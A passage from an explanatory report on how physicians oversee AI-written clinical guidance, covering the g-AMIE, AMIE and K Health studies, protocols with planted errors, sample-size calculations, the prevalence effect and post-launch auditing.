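Any gain in the average score would therefore need to be broken down into cases with correct advice and cases with errors. The score also gives most weight to the top diagnosis. According to the copy of the registry entry in Syfrah, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points and each plausible alternative earns one. Since the treatment group sees both cues, the trial cannot separate their effects. A high accuracy figure alone might increase trust.

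Participants in this trial have the whole case, so a red signal gives them a reason to reread it. At level 1, the signal is useful only if it leads to a further step, such as opening the record or passing the patient to a colleague who can. The rating models would also have to read the record to detect omissions.

### Training

Participants in the first Lahore trial had all taken a 20-hour course and still did much worse with faulty advice, so such a course is not enough. The trial doesn't show that the course was useless, as is sometimes concluded, because there was no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians' performance might have dropped further.

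The other Lahore trial has the same gap. Training may not explain why the benefit was 27.5 points in Pakistan but two points in the American trial by Goh and colleagues. Physicians without AI scored 42.6% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States, so the Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve. Physicians in the American AI-first and AI-second groups also gained 7 to 10 points on the cases Goh's team had used, without taking such a course. The design of their system, which was built for joint diagnosis, may have mattered more than their knowledge of AI, although they had used generative AI more than Goh's participants had.

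To test whether training reduces over-reliance, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to a course or to no course, then give both groups a mix of correct and wrong advice. They should count how often physicians reject the wrong advice and how often they accept the correct advice, because a course that only made physicians afraid of the advice would lead them to reject more of both kinds.

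The content of the course also matters. General lessons about hallucinations teach physicians that errors exist, which most already know. More specific lessons teach them to write down a diagnosis before reading the guidance, to avoid treating the model's agreement as a second opinion if it has read theirs, and to ask which serious condition the guidance leaves out. At level 1, a trained physician who asks that last question about the breathless patient will think of a clot, and will then need someone to look at the record or the patient's legs.

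## Overseeing an AI that has also taken the history

In the workflows described so far, a clinician questioned the patient before any model wrote guidance. Some newer systems interview the patient and then write guidance from the interview. The AI therefore chooses which questions to ask as well as which answers to report, and the record contains only what the patient says in answer to those questions or volunteers.

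Suppose the breathless patient describes the problem to such a system from home. The AI asks about cough, fever and chest pain but not about the legs, and the patient doesn't mention the swollen calf because it seems unrelated. The transcript is accurate and complete, but it doesn't mention the calf. A physician won't find it by reading every line, and software won't find it by comparing the guidance with the record, because it is missing from both. A physician at level 4 is no better off than one at level 1 when the AI never elicited a fact, and has to question or examine the patient to discover it.

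This doesn't make an AI interview worse than a human one. Physicians also forget to ask things, and unlike an AI, they may have to hurry because other patients are waiting.

### How g-AMIE works

Google has published the most detailed test of this arrangement. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe g-AMIE, a version of the company's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text and leaves all medical advice to a physician, who reviews the case later. It runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has long since superseded, and works in four steps:

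1. The AI asks about the complaint, earlier illnesses, drugs, family history and social circumstances. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarizes the patient's answers and asks whether anything is missing.
2. Before each reply reaches the patient, a separate check looks for a diagnosis or recommendation meant for that patient. If it finds one, the software rewrites the reply.
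3. After the interview, the AI writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: the patient's account (subjective), measurements and findings (objective), likely diagnoses with reasons (assessment) and next steps (plan). It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and what to do.
4. A physician reviews the case on one screen, with the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

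Ten physicians helped design the review screen, and all of them wanted access to the transcript. The transcript is the complete record of the interview, so the reviewer works at level 4 for everything the AI elicited.

### The simulated trial

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases played by patient actors. Each case also went to two control groups, who interviewed the actors by text under the same ban on giving advice and wrote the same kind of note and message. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Then 20 primary care physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interviews. Independent physicians rated the results using an answer key for each case.

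| | g-AMIE | Primary care physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-flag questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |

Red-flag questions help reveal or rule out a serious condition. Each case had ten, so g-AMIE missed between three and four on average. Vedadi and colleagues point out that even a very good clinician would not ask all ten. A missed question also does no harm if the answer would have been no, or if the patient brings the matter up anyway. The 64.2% shows that reviewers regularly received transcripts with such gaps, but for these reasons it does not measure safety.

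The human groups did worse, but the conditions did not suit them. They had no training in text consultations, and physicians in particular are used to giving advice during the consultation. The figures for the first diagnosis came from an automatic rater that, like g-AMIE, ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the independent physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses highest.

Reviewers lowered the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in 21.7% of scenarios (13 cases) and improved it in 6.7% (4 cases). The independent physicians judged that 43.3% of g-AMIE's messages had not received appropriate edits. They considered the reviewer's decision appropriate in half of the cases.

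Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text did in an earlier study of AMIE. Typed consultations are slow, so the saving over a telephone call or an ordinary visit could be much smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on those from the human groups, probably because its notes were wordier.

### What one interview left out

One published case is a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain and a probable peptic ulcer. g-AMIE asked about her meals, bowel movements, weight, drugs and family history, but not about blood in her vomit. When it asked at the end whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had twice looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby.

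A clinician from the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group interviewed the same character and asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit. The actor mentioned the coffee grounds and also black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE's closing summary of its own interview does not include black stools. The actor may have improvised differently in the two conversations, but the direct question helped. The final open question helped too, because this patient was worried about what she had seen. A real patient who didn't know what coffee grounds meant might not have mentioned them.

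The patient also told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed, but the AI's closing summary omitted it. The draft message advised her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not mention ibuprofen. The reviewer added a useful warning about when to go to hospital, but no advice on ibuprofen, and sent the message. The reviewer could have caught this omission because her statement was in the transcript on screen, but could not have learned about the black stools by reading more carefully.

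### Why review added so little

One possible explanation for the weak effect of review is that g-AMIE was already better at diagnosis than its reviewers, so they had few mistakes to correct and many chances to make a good diagnosis worse. The results fit this fairly well, because improvements rose roughly in step with mistakes. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 11 of the 60 cases, compared with 28 for the physicians and 22 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewers improved the diagnosis in 4, 12 and 10 cases respectively. The comparison is rough because an automatic rater counted the mistakes and physicians judged the improvements. Vedadi and colleagues suggest instead that the contrast between the groups could be a form of regression towards the mean, in which unusually good results tend to get worse and poor ones to get better.

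But the AI's lead in diagnosis cannot explain why so many messages still needed different edits. According to the automatic rater, g-AMIE's plans contained only 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, so reviewers had plenty to add. They improved its follow-up recommendations but made its choice of tests worse.

The reviewers also had no training for this task, and they could only send the message or request a follow-up consultation. In interviews afterwards, they asked for ways to call the patient back, schedule tests or summon an ambulance. They also found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for patients, colleagues and billing departments at once. Vedadi and colleagues expect that familiarity with the system would improve the results. This is plausible, but the trial had no trained group, and trained reviewers might just learn to approve g-AMIE's messages faster.

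Disagreement about what makes a good note may account for some of the apparent harm. Across the three groups, reviewers thought about 40% of sections needed clinically significant edits, yet the independent raters saw no significant overall improvement in the diagnoses or plans. Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for its diagnoses. A busy colleague might prefer the shorter note, but a rater comparing it with an answer key might mark it down. The trial didn't specify a clinic or its resources, so reviewers and raters may have had different settings in mind.

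These explanations are compatible. The AI's lead, perhaps with some regression towards the mean, may account for much of the result on diagnosis. The lack of training and options, and the disagreement about notes, seem more relevant to the messages. Having some reviewers work from the transcript without g-AMIE's note would have separated the explanations better, by showing how well the reviewers diagnosed unaided and whether their edits reduced the quality of the AI's answers to that level.

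On any of these readings, a hospital can't assume that an experienced physician's review improves the average text. Review may still be worthwhile for catching rare, serious errors, which would barely affect an average over 60 cases. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers could consistently correct confabulations, the false statements in the notes. The reported confabulation rates were 12.5% for g-AMIE, 21% for the physicians and 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

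This is much more encouraging than the catch rates for drafts, but it comes from reading examples. The researchers didn't plant errors or publish how many errors reviewers missed. Reviewers also had a short transcript to check against. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, so its note described an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can correct this by finding the pain in the transcript, but a physician with only the note would see a sensible argument against gallbladder disease.

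### AMIE with real patients

Between April and November 2025, a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tried AMIE with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 100 adults completed a text interview with it up to five days before an urgent appointment, and 98 of them attended. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

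This version ran on newer Gemini models and told patients which diagnoses were possible. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. The clinician who made the decisions then saw the patient in person or remotely, so the study tested an aid to an ordinary visit rather than review by a clinician who never sees the patient.

Before the visit, staff sent the clinician the transcript and a summary that included the possible diagnoses. The AI also wrote a management plan, but the researchers withheld it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits, and for 16 of those they said they'd had no chance to read the material. Emailing it took time, so a version built into the record system might help.

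In 57% of the other 44 surveys, clinicians thought the AI interview had definitely or probably changed what they did, and in 18% they thought it had not. The surveys do not show what the clinicians changed or whether the changes were improvements.

In interviews, clinicians described spending less of the visit gathering information and more verifying what the AI had gathered. That saves effort, but it could also narrow the conversation. A physician verifying an account of cough and fever will ask about cough and fever, and the swollen calf may again go unmentioned. Some of the supervising physicians warned of this kind of anchoring. Unlike a reviewer of transcripts, though, a physician in the room may notice the leg.

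The live supervisors never had to stop a chat. The preprint lists three occasions on which they added or corrected something:

- One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have.
- One clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected the AI's belief that the patient's past surgery was still to come.

Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which reports on the *Lancet* version.

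The question about a possible emergency is the most relevant here because the supervisor had to get information that the AI's interview had left unclear. A reviewer who opened the transcript days later would have had to contact the patient for it. The supervisors' remarks give only a minimum count of such gaps, since nobody asked them to list every question they would have added. Physicians who later rated the transcripts found the family history inadequate in four of the 98 cases, the past medical history in two and the drug history in one. They could see that a topic was missing but couldn't tell from the transcript what the patient would have answered.

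The AI's questions also brought out facts that the clinic didn't have. Two people had to leave the study during their chats because they wanted to discuss topics it excluded, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, rather than the reason noted for their appointment.

Eight weeks later, physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the chart. AMIE had ranked it first in 56% of cases, among its top three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and AMIE's list could have influenced the clinician treating the patient. AMIE had no access to the chart, so it could learn many of the facts recorded there only by asking the patient.

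The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI interview led to better decisions. It excluded patients who needed emergency care, and Google's parent company paid for it. Google has since developed a version for live video but has so far tested it only in simulations. Palepu (2026) introduces this version in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*. Video could show a swollen calf, but only if someone thinks to point the camera at the leg.

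### K Health at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, was using AI interviews in routine care in 2024. Patients of its virtual clinic answer an average of 25 questions in an app, which takes about five minutes. The software, made by K Health, combines conventional machine-learning models with medical rules. It uses the answers and the patient's hospital record to rank possible diagnoses and suggest prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician sees every patient by video before deciding.

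Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 of these visits from June and July 2024. The physician's screen opened with a summary of the symptoms, and the AI's recommendations appeared only if the physician scrolled down. The software didn't record which physicians scrolled down. Co-author Caroline Goldzweig calls this the study's "major uncertainty" in ConsultantLive's *Cedars Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care*.

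The physicians' decisions differed from the AI's recommendations in 43.2% of visits. These differences cannot be treated as corrections, because a physician who never scrolled down had not seen the recommendations. The study therefore does not measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors or relied on it too much. It compares physicians who had spoken to the patient with an AI that had also questioned the patient and had read the record.

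Reviewing physicians rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions as optimal in 67.1%. They preferred the AI in 20.8% of visits and the treating physician in 11.3%. The table shows some of the reasons they gave for 111 visits in which the ratings differed and at least one was poor.

| Why one did better | Share of the 111 visits |
|---|---|
| The physician left out suitable tests or treated without them | 22.8% |
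| The physician departed from guidelines, for example with antibiotics for a virus | 16.3% |
| The AI sent the patient to the emergency department needlessly | 8.0% |
| The patient's account changed between the chat and the video visit | 6.2% |
| The physician saw something on video that contradicted the AI's diagnosis | 4.4% |

The last two rows cover about 12 visits in which the physician did better because of information that was not in the AI interview. Some patients mentioned a recent COVID-19 infection only on video, or contradicted what they had told the app about breathlessness. In other visits, the physician saw thrush in the mouth or a burst blood vessel in the eye. A physician who signed off using only the full AI interview transcript and the hospital record would not have had these facts.

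Twelve visits are about one in 40 of the total. The share would probably be higher among all patients, because the study covered only complaints the AI was known to handle well and excluded 133 visits in which it withheld recommendations for lack of confidence.

On these ratings, following the AI every time would have improved more visits than it harmed. But the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the rating. Nobody tracked the patients' outcomes. The figures still suggest that physicians' time is best spent talking to patients and looking at them, because these physicians added less by choosing standard tests and treatments. A physician who only reviews a transcript can do neither.

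### Showing reviewers what nobody asked

A reviewer may not notice that a question is missing from a transcript, but software can check the transcript against a list. For their research, Vedadi and colleagues built an automatic rater that determined whether the interviewer had asked directly about each red flag. A general question about family history did not count as asking about a specific item. A clinic could run a similar check after every interview and display "leg swelling: not asked" beside the note. g-AMIE's software already writes "N/A" in any section of the note that the transcript has no information for, but a standard note has no section for legs, so "N/A" would not reveal that the question about leg swelling was missed.

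Writing the list would be harder in a clinic than in the trial, where the case writers knew each diagnosis. For a real patient with breathlessness, the list would have to cover every dangerous cause, so it would be longer and most of its flags would be irrelevant. Reviewers who see too many flags will stop reading them. One solution is to give the list to the AI during the interview and show the reviewer only the questions that remain unanswered.

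The reviewer then needs a way to ask them. In the g-AMIE trial, asking required a full follow-up consultation, which reviewers requested in only 4 of the 60 cases. A button that sends a single question back to the patient would make asking much easier. The breathless patient could report the swollen calf in a one-line reply, and the physician would know to arrange urgent care.

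## Testing a workflow before use and watching it in use

None of the studies described so far measured how many more errors physicians catch with the record open, so a hospital considering guidance-only review has to test this with its own physicians.

Evaluations before launch often only ask clinicians to rate the text. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Cancer patients use an app to report symptoms, drugs, weight, temperature and mood between appointments, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarizes the entries for clinicians. Nineteen participants read summaries, looked through the patients' data, and rated each summary from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy and completeness. None of these ratings was below 3.

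The written comments were more useful than the scores. Some participants reported dosing errors because they expected medication details that the model had never received. Others thought summaries were outdated because nothing showed which period they covered. Careology, the company behind the app, says it has fixed these problems and now shows the source data with each summary.

A second model also scored 103 summaries. It gave some very low marks for completeness, mostly because they did not meet the prompt's requirement to repeat the patient's name in every sentence. It also found real errors, such as a past chemotherapy appointment listed as upcoming.

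Careology's staff wrote the study. The participants were volunteers who read each summary before the data, which may have drawn their attention to the facts in the summary. None of them had to make a decision from a summary or find a planted error, so the ratings cannot show whether a clinician could safely rely on the summary alone.

### A test protocol

The test should use past or invented patients in a copy of the record system, so that a wrong decision cannot harm anyone. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends this kind of separate environment for tools that handle patient messages.

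1. Choose one decision, such as the diagnosis of breathless patients, and a set of cases that includes the dangerous causes. Two clinicians read each full record and agree on the right answer before they see any guidance.
2. Let the model write guidance for every case as it would in use. Clinicians check each text against the record and correct it.
3. Make a faulty copy of each corrected text by planting one error that could change the decision. Plant omissions in half of the copies and false statements in the other half, modelled on mistakes found in step 2.
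4. Assign physicians at random to the record only, guidance only, or guidance with the record. Those with guidance receive a mix of correct and faulty texts, but never both versions of the same case. Vary which cases are faulty from one physician to the next.
5. Tell physicians that the model makes mistakes, but not how many or where.
6. Log the time taken and every opening of the record. Let physicians order a test, ask for more information or decline to decide if the real workflow allows it.
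7. Have clinicians score the decisions without knowing which group they came from or whether the guidance was faulty.

Omissions are harder to plant than false statements because a note can state the same fact in several places. When Fox and colleagues built their test notes, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. They tried to remove every trace of a fact 126 times, and 55 of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Someone other than the person who planted the omission should therefore search the whole text for the missing fact. Some planted omissions should deliberately leave a trace of the fact, since real omissions often do.

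The test should also use the same screen physicians will use in practice. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer AI errors when they had to type the right value as well as flag the wrong one. If physicians only have to tick a box during the test, the results could therefore overstate how many errors they would correct in practice.

The record-only group has no guidance, so the design produces five sets of results, one from that group and two from each of the others.

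| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Guidance only and record only, when guidance is correct | Do physicians lose anything by not seeing the record when the model has made no mistake? |
| Guidance with record and record only, when guidance is correct | Does guidance improve decisions or save time? |
| Guidance only and guidance with record, when guidance is faulty | How many more errors do physicians catch when they can open the record? |
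| Guidance with record and record only, when guidance is faulty | How often does wrong guidance mislead physicians who could have checked it? |
| Guidance only and record only, when guidance is faulty | How much harm does a faulty text do in guidance-only review? |

Record systems already keep logs that can show what physicians opened. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to study how 75 health professionals in New York handled AI drafts. If physicians in the third group rarely open the record, the hospital's level 4 workflow is level 1 in practice. But a higher catch rate among those who did open it would not prove that opening it helped, because careful physicians probably open more records and also read guidance more closely.

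### What to measure

The hospital should report accuracy separately for cases with correct guidance and cases with faulty guidance. It should also report the catch rate, the false alarm rate and the time from opening the case to the decision, including any time spent reading the record.

When guidance is wrong, the rate at which physicians catch the error can differ from the accuracy of their decisions. A physician may reject a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia and then wrongly settle on heart failure. In the guidance-only group, a physician who declines to decide because something in the text seems wrong has made a catch if the text is faulty and raised a false alarm if it is not.

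The share of errors a reviewer catches means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every text catches every error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) addresses this problem in AI checkers by giving credit only when a checker judges both the correct and the corrupted version of a text correctly, so a checker that flags everything or nothing scores zero. This scoring doesn't suit physicians, who would recognize the second version of a case, so a test with physicians has to report both rates together.

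Average accuracy depends on how many of the test's texts are faulty. Suppose physicians using workflow A are right 90% of the time when the guidance is correct and 30% when it is wrong, while those using workflow B are right 87% and 80% of the time, respectively.

| Share of faulty texts | Average accuracy, A | Average accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| 10% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 83.5% |

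When 5% of the texts are faulty, the two workflows look equally good, but physicians using A follow most of the model's errors. If a software update or a new group of patients doubles the share of faulty texts, A becomes clearly worse. A hospital that knows a workflow's accuracy with correct texts and with faulty ones can calculate its average accuracy for any error rate.

Edit rate, the share of the text that physicians change, is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In the UC Davis scribe pilot, Taylor and colleagues found that individual physicians changed, on average, between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, yet gave a perfect quality score to all 26 notes they rated. Family physicians changed 8.3%, and some of their notes had serious faults. So much of the editing probably reflected personal style.

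Physicians also add facts that the model could not have known. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 consultations documented with a commercial scribe and estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. The physician may have seen a later test result or spoken to a colleague. Such edits improve the note, but they don't show that the physician caught an error.

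Time saved has to be weighed against the extra errors that get through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a break-even figure:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per text / extra errors per text

In the earlier worked example, 80 errors per 1,000 texts remained when physicians saw only the guidance and 44 when they always opened the record, a difference of 0.036 per text. If guidance-only review saves five minutes per patient, it saves time overall only if correcting a missed error takes less than 5 / 0.036, or about 139 minutes. This may hold for a misfiled appointment, but correction time doesn't measure the harm from a missed clot in the lung.

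### How many physicians the test needs

Biro's physicians caught about 33% of the faulty drafts, as PcMED Project reports. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether opening the record would double that to 66%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For two groups of equal size, the number of independent judgements in each is

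n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power. With catch rates of 0.33 and 0.66, the formula gives 32.1, which rounds up to 33 judgements in each group.

Judgements by the same physician are not independent, because a careful reader tends to catch more errors than a hurried one. If each physician receives m faulty texts and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four faulty texts and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so each group needs 53 judgements, or 14 physicians.

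| Catch rates to tell apart | Faulty texts per physician | Physicians per group |
|---|---|---|
| 33% and 66% | 4 | 14 |
| 33% and 66% | 8 | 10 |
| 33% and 50% | 4 | 52 |

Doubling the number of faulty texts reduces the number of people needed in each group only from 14 to 10, because the same people make the extra judgements. Even so, with eight planted errors each, the 19 participants at Guy's and St Thomas' would almost have been enough for two groups of 10.

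A test of this size can reveal a large difference in catch rates, but it is too small to show that physicians decide as accurately from correct guidance as from the record. To rule out a drop in accuracy of more than five percentage points, the hospital would need around 1,000 independent judgements in each group, assuming accuracy is about 80%. The test is also too small to compare omissions with false statements, since each physician sees only two of each.

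### Why physicians miss more errors when errors are rare

A test needs frequent errors to measure how well physicians catch them. If only 2% of texts were faulty, a physician would have to read 200 to encounter four. But people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

The best clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study in which researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of all the mammograms the 14 radiologists read in that period. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half showed cancer.

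| | Routine work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, so those cancers were visible to a reader who expected to find some. The laboratory and routine work differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The researchers argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

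Reading guidance is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. But the cause is probably the same, because a physician who has approved 200 sound texts has little reason to expect a fault in the next one. A hospital should therefore assume that its physicians will catch fewer errors in daily use than in the test. It can narrow the gap by planting four errors among 40 texts instead of 18, though this takes more of the physicians' time.

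Beliefs about the error rate may have a similar effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. The experiment included no people, but it suggests a risk in telling physicians a vendor's overstated accuracy figure.

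Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed an average of 51% of them. Majority votes of seven students did even worse, because voting helps only if most of the voters are right.

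### Whether physician and model fail on the same patients

A physician protects patients from a model's mistakes only by being right in the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose that each misdiagnoses 20 of the same 100 patients. The physician could correct anywhere from none to all 20 of the model's errors, depending on how many patients both misdiagnose.

| | Errors independent | Errors coincide |
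|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 |
| Only the physician wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Only the model wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 |

In the left-hand column, the two disagree about 32 patients, which alerts the hospital to those cases, and only four wrong diagnoses go unnoticed. In the right-hand column, the two always agree, so all 20 wrong diagnoses go unnoticed.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that every hospital measure these four numbers before adopting a model. Physicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs the model on the same information, and evaluators score both answers against a standard set in advance. When the physician and the model disagree in practice, a second physician who has seen neither answer should decide.

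In the example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician is therefore wrong in 9.5% of cases overall and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The actual 1.5% is about twice that. Some overlap is normal because certain patients are hard for everyone to diagnose.

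Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if it and the clinician err on the same cases more than 1.2 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. They calculate that, at these error rates, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass this test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts review that many cases, so the audit is more useful for finding the kinds of patients on whom both fail than as a strict pass mark. The audit's designers say that nobody has yet published one of a hospital's own cases.

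The result also doesn't carry over to guidance-only review, because the physicians in the audit have the record. A physician who sees only the model's text is not an independent second reader. If the guidance leaves out the swollen calf, the model and the physician both miss the clot, even if the physician would have caught it by reading the triage note. Amoei and colleagues advise repeating the audit with clinicians using the model. For a level 1 workflow, physicians in the repeat should see only the guidance. The increase in cases where both are wrong then shows how much independence the workflow has removed.

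### Monitoring after launch

Once the workflow is in use, the hospital no longer knows which texts are faulty. One way to find out is for a clinician to read the full record for a random sample of texts each month. The clinician should list the important facts and make the decision before seeing the guidance, so it does not influence what they look for. The sample has to be random because complaints and physicians' reports reveal only the errors that someone noticed, as in the Stanford pilot. Automatic omission detectors can select more texts for review, but they miss too many omissions to replace the random sample.

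These checks take time. Physicians in the UC Davis pilot needed a median of 38 seconds to fill in a short form about a note, but they were rating their own patients' notes from memory. If an auditor needs ten minutes to read each record, 300 audits take 50 hours.

Even 300 audits without a harmful error leave considerable doubt. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 1% and 300 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications of the resulting rule that, with no events in n cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. In a hospital that signs 50,000 texts a year, a rate of 1% would mean 500 harmful errors a year.

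The rule assumes that the auditors would have recognized any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked before trusting a count of zero. If the auditors catch only one in three harmful errors, 300 audits that find no harm are compatible with a harmful error rate of about 3%.

Audits of guidance measure the model's errors. To measure how many of those errors physicians catch in daily work, a hospital can plant test cases among the real ones, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. They gave each test case a fictitious name and number and kept it out of any official report. The radiologists had agreed to take part in the study, and none reported recognizing a test case as it came up. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report on a test case, the researchers revealed that it was a test. Evans and colleagues suggest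 that hospitals could use the method routinely to check quality.

A test case for AI-written guidance would be an invented patient whose guidance contains one planted error. The software must stop any prescription or referral for these patients from leaving the system, and the hospital should tell physicians in advance that it uses such cases. Ten cases a month would give 120 results in a year. If physicians caught half of the errors, the true catch rate would probably be between about 41% and 59%, or in a somewhat wider range if a few physicians handled most of the cases.

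Test cases with feedback may also make physicians more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added many extra targets to a search for simulated tumours. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from non-targets.

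Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile if a false alarm means only a few extra minutes checking the record. A few test cases a month probably won't affect alertness much, so they are useful mainly for measurement.

The hospital should decide before launch which results would make it suspend the workflow, and name someone with the authority to do so. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a new audit after every significant change of model version. A new model can make fewer mistakes overall while more of them fall on the patients whom physicians also misdiagnose, and anyone checking only the average error rate would see an improvement.
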